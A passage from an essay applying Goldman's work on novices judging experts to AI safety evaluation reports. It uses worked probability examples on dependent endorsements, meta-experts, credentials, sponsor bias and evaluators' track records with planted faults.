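- other experts' assessments of their competence, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice usually can't judge whether an expert's technical premises are true, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while another leaves several unanswered. Goldman regards this as inconclusive evidence of greater expertise, and warns that a confident manner can mislead. Some objections take little technical knowledge to understand. For example, METR pointed out that the lowest answer option in Anthropic's survey was "<50% chance". A general reader can see why that is a problem and look for Anthropic's reply.

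Agreement between evaluators does not always add evidence. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as accurate as the guru, but their opinions add nothing for a novice who already knows the guru's. Even a follower who sometimes disagrees may add nothing. A follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

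We can apply this to evaluators A and B. A's clean report has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which leaves a 9.1% chance of a fault if the odds were even beforehand. Suppose B runs no tests but reads A's report and decides whether to endorse it. The ratio for the report and the endorsement together is

A's ratio × (chance that B endorses a mistaken clean report / chance that B endorses a correct one)

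If B endorses 80% of A's clean reports whether or not they are correct, the chance of a fault after B endorses a report stays at 9.1%. If B endorses 80% of the correct reports but only 40% of the mistaken ones, the chance falls to 4.8%. B can therefore add evidence without running any tests, as long as B reads A's reports critically enough to endorse mistaken ones less often than correct ones.

Goldman therefore considers the number of agreeing experts a poor guide on its own. A small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other. He says a novice who knows roughly how creationists and evolutionary scientists form their beliefs should not side with the creationists, even if the creationists outnumbered the scientists.

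David Coady disputes part of this argument in *When experts disagree* (2006), arguing that followers' opinions are not always worthless and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion may be informative, for example, if the follower chose carefully whom to follow. Suppose a reader thinks A's detection rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, so A's clean report leaves a 28.6% chance of a fault. The reader then learns that a government institute tested A on planted faults and now always adopts A's verdicts. The institute's test would approve an evaluator with the higher rate 90% of the time and one with the lower rate 10% of the time. The chance of a fault falls to 13.8% because the institute's choice of A is evidence that A is reliable. Its agreement with A about this particular system adds no further evidence.

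In Goldman's terms, the institute acts as a "meta-expert", someone who judges other experts' competence. Credentials provide similar evidence, because they show that established experts approved of someone's knowledge and methods. But those experts may share a bias. If everyone who certifies AI evaluators learned to look for the same faults, a certificate shows only that the new evaluator looks for those faults too.

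A novice can often find out about an expert's interests more easily than about their competence. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. This gap is a good reason to ask who sponsored a favourable study. It doesn't prove that the companies' researchers were dishonest, since the companies may have chosen to sponsor studies of more promising drugs. A bias that affects a whole field is harder for novices to detect, because there may be no unbiased experts for comparison.

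Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about which experts to trust. A novice today can't check an astronomer's prediction that Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to. People who repeatedly make such predictions correctly must know something that others don't. Novices can then trust those experts' judgements about other experts, and may have some reason to trust the people those experts train.

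AI evaluators can build this kind of record, for example by publishing in advance how many planted faults they expect to find and then having the person who planted them reveal the answers. Someone can also show that a report on a released system was wrong by finding a reproducible fault of the kind the evaluators looked for. If no one reports such a fault in the year after release, that is much weaker evidence that the report was right, because the fault may be rare or the people who found it may have kept it to themselves.

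### What a reader has to know

Readers who can't inspect the evidence need good reason to believe that competent evaluators examined each part of the claim, for the system version and use it covers, and had a good chance of finding the relevant faults. They don't need to understand every test. If they want to count the evaluators' agreement as extra evidence, they also need reason to think that each evaluator could have caught some of the others' mistakes. And they need to know whether anyone with an interest in the answer could have changed or withheld a report.

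Someone must also have checked that the separate findings are enough to support the overall claim. Readers can take this person's word for it too, but as Hardwig points out, a chain of trust has to end with people who have the evidence.

Readers also need to know whether each evaluator was free to say it had a reason for doubt, even if it couldn't explain the reason. The biology team's report on biology would look the same with or without the secret. A reader could learn that something was wrong only by asking whether the team would endorse the whole claim.
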